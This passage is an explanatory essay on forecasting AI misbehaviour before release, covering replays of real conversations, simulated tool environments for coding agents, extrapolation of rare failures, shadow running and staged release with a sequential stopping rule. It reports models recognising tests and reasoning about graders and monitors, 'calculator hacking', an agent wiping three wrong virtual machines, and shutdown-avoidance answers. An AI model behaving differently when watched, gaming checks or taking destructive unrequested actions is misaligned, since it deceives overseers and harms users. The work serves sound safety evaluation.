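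The hotel team's remedy was to calculate the range from past errors, and the published rates allow a rough test of it. In the 18 earlier forecasts of harmful content, the geometric mean of the ratio of actual rate to forecast was 1.37. The spread of those errors gives an 80% range from 0.6 to 3.1 times a new forecast. For GPT-5.4, 18 of the 20 actual rates fall inside that range, and the exceptions are extremism and calculator hacking.

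Correcting the forecasts themselves works less well. Multiplying every GPT-5.4 forecast by 1.37 removes most of the bias toward low forecasts, leaving nine too low and 11 too high, but it barely reduces the average error, from a factor of 1.75 to 1.73. The same happened with the students who predicted when they would finish a computer tutorial.

A separate correction for each behaviour doesn't help either. For example, if the simulation found only half of the old model's hateful replies, a developer might double its forecast for the new model. This kind of correction improves about half of the 27 published forecasts of harmful content and worsens the rest. The counts are small, which adds noise, but the result gives little support to the idea that the gap between test and use stays the same from one launch to the next.

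The actual rates also changed over time. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when OpenAI replaced that model with the next. Changes to the model's standing instructions may have caused some of this variation. A forecast therefore needs to state which weeks it covers. Williams and colleagues think it would have been better to replay only the most recent conversations.

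### Finding misbehaviour that nobody was tracking

A replay can also reveal a new kind of failure. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues report that their automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before that model's release. They tested this retrospectively, on one fairly common behaviour.

For GPT-5.4, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and its search of 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times in the search. The team assumed that it would detect anything that appeared at least ten times, which is generous for a behaviour that nobody has described yet.

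OpenAI says its replays can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic reply occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

### Whether the model notices

Replaying real conversations removes most of the clues a model could use to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort records of its own work into tests and real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports a rate of 5.1% for replayed ones. The rate for conventional tests was 98.9% to 100%, apparently because they contained obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

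They also checked how often the model's written reasoning considered how someone would grade or monitor it. GPT-5.2's reasoning did so in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% of runs in two groups of tests designed to provoke misconduct. The rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

These results show that a replay puts the model in a situation much closer to real use than a conventional test does. They don't show how much the model's behaviour changed when it recognised a test. The advantage of replays may be smaller for agents. In a later simulation of coding work, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, though other models had done that work.

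### Replaying an agent's work

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. Suppose a refund agent looks up an order before replying. If the replay uses the live shop system, the order may have changed since the original request, and the unreleased agent could issue an actual refund. If the replay has no shop system, the agent can't look up the order or issue a refund.

Williams and colleagues had another model play the part of the tools. They used about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex. When the new agent ran a command, the stand-in model wrote the response. To make that response realistic, it could consult:

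- the original record of the task, including any tool failures
- a copy of the code as it had been at the time
- a collection of past commands and the responses to them
- outside services, which it could read but not change

A judge model then saw a real ending and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the stand-in model had none of the four kinds of help, and 49.5% of the time when the stand-in had all four, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulation and the judge against each other, so a new judge might find differences that this one missed. In the GPT-6 Astra simulation, a different judge picked the simulated ending 42.6% of the time.

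OpenAI now uses this method before releases, and its record so far is mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) published estimates, such as harassment in about 0.056% of replies, and warned that some were probably biased. By the time the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was ready, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those estimates with GPT-5.5's real rates. A developer who wants a track record has to keep the old version of the test after building a better one.

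The coding simulation for GPT-5.6 Sol did better. In it, the model took actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one real case of such severe misbehaviour, a user told the agent to delete three virtual machines, and when it couldn't find them, it wiped three others. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its employees' real use of the new model. However, some of the replayed tasks came from employees who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation was not strictly a forecast.

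OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found 34 severe cases, compared with 73 when GPT-5.6 Sol did the same tasks. That is a drop of 53%, though given random variation the true drop could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. OpenAI treats these results as a guide to risk within the company, because outside customers use the agent differently.

Even a perfect simulation of this kind wouldn't show how often a refund agent fails. Each replay covers only the agent's last turn, and the graders look for misconduct, so an agent that refunds the wrong order by mistake would pass. A developer could also check the final database, but would then need the correct result for each replayed request. The agent might also ask a question that the original customer never answered.

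A shop launching its first agent has no agent traffic to replay, although it may have records of customers talking to its staff. It can also replay other people's conversations, but these give less accurate forecasts. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The WildChat forecasts still correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

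### Extrapolating to failures too rare to see

A developer who sees no failures in a thousand requests can use the rule of three to set an upper bound on the failure rate, but the rule counts every success equally, even though some requests may have come much closer to failure than others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used those near misses to forecast what would happen with many more requests.

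They start from the chance that a particular request produces the bad behaviour if the model answers it again and again. Most requests have a tiny chance, and much of the danger comes from the worst few. As the number of requests n grows, so does the chance $p_n$ that belongs to the worst of them. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a regular pattern,

$$-\log p_n = C\,n^{-k},$$

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

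Suppose the worst of 100 requests typically causes a failure once in 10,000 attempts, or $10^{-4}$, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 1,000 attempts, or $10^{-3}$. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3, when the number of requests grows tenfold. If the pattern holds, the next two tenfold increases will shrink it to 2.25 and then to about 1.7. The worst of 10,000 requests would then cause a failure about 0.6% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 2% of the time.

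Many small chances of failure can also add up. If the model answers 100,000 requests once each, and each answer has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on attempts to get instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. They generated 100,000 requests for each substance and tried them on Claude models that are now long out of date. They used at most 1,000 requests to forecast the risk from the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. These forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 requests were used to forecast for 90,000.

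Some of the other forecasts were far off. The average error was about fiftyfold, though many of the probabilities were so small that even a large multiple was still tiny. Unlike OpenAI's replays, the method usually erred on the side of caution. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test requests.

The method also worked fairly well without hostile users. Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as for a sales or medical assistant, and asked multiple-choice questions about whether it would seek power or avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points on questions where no instructions in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one. A model's answers to multiple-choice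 questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

Applying the method to an agent would be expensive. In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues could read the chance of a particular sentence directly from the model, without generating thousands of answers. They couldn't do this for a hotel agent that changes a booking over twenty steps, so they would have to run the same request hundreds of times and check each result. The forecast also depends on future requests resembling the test requests. If no test request involves a wedding party, the ten riskiest requests can't be used to estimate the chance that the agent will cancel a wedding party's booking.

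### Shadow running and gradual release

In shadow running, a new agent receives copies of live requests while staff or the old agent keep doing the work. The new agent's actions go to a copy of the booking system or are discarded. The hotel team could compare the change the agent would have made with the one staff made, and have someone investigate each disagreement, since staff also make mistakes.

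Shadow running avoids two sources of error in OpenAI's replays, because the requests are current and the agent can run on the same software that will serve real guests. But guests never see the agent's replies. If the agent asks for an arrival date and the receptionist asks for a surname, the guest's next message answers the receptionist. After the first difference like this, the team can no longer tell how the agent's conversation would have gone.

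Gradual release gives the agent real control over a small share of requests. It is the only one of these methods that measures the actual failure rate, including the effects of guests' reactions to the agent and of its actions on later work. But real guests suffer the failures.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. It first allowed restricted use inside the company, then opened the model to more of its staff. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first at release, and ChatGPT's paying subscribers were to follow within days. A few days may be enough to count failures that show up immediately, but a hotel guest might not discover a wrong booking until arriving a month later.

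The first users also need to resemble the later ones. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before its release, but organisations that get early access may be more skilled or more patient than ordinary customers. The hotel chain can avoid this problem by sending a random sample of requests, such as one in fifty, to the new agent and leaving the rest with the old system. Both need to run at the same time because rates can vary more between weeks than between models, as they did in the ChatGPT data. If the chain compared the new agent's results in July with the old one's in June, the holiday season might explain the difference.

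A gradual release needs a rule, set in advance, for when to stop. Without one, a team that wants to launch can explain away each failure as it comes. The forecast provides the numbers for such a rule. The hotel team forecast an 8.5% failure rate, with a range up to 18.6%. Suppose the chain can cope with the first figure but not the second. A method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s keeps a running score of which rate fits the results better. Each failure adds to the score and each success subtracts from it:

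$$\text{failure: } \log\frac{0.186}{0.085}\approx +0.78, \qquad \text{success: } \log\frac{0.814}{0.915}\approx -0.12.$$

The team stops the release if the score reaches +2.94, and gives the agent more requests if it falls to −2.94. These limits are the logarithms of 19 and 1/19, which keep the chance of each wrong decision to about 5%. In terms of failures, the rule is:

| Requests checked so far | Widen the release | Stop the release |
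|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 failures or fewer | 10 or more |
| 100 | 9 or fewer | 17 or more |
| 200 | 22 or fewer | 30 or more |

While the score is between the two limits, the team keeps the launch at the same size. The team can check the score after every request without raising the chance of error, unlike with an ordinary significance test. If the agent's true failure rate is either 8.5% or 18.6%, a decision takes about 50 to 70 requests on average. A rate in between takes longer and could lead to either decision. Staff have to check the actual bookings, not the agent's account of them. If the engineers change the agent during the launch, the count starts again.

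This rule doesn't protect the chain against rare disasters. If the agent cancels a wedding party's rooms once in a thousand requests, the first hundred will probably contain no such case, and the chain will widen the release. The chain also needs a rule that stops the release after one such cancellation. Jones and colleagues suggest also tracking near misses after launch, by measuring how close the riskiest requests so far have come to causing a failure. The chain could then forecast how many more requests the agent can handle before a disaster becomes likely, and stop the agent before it reaches that number.
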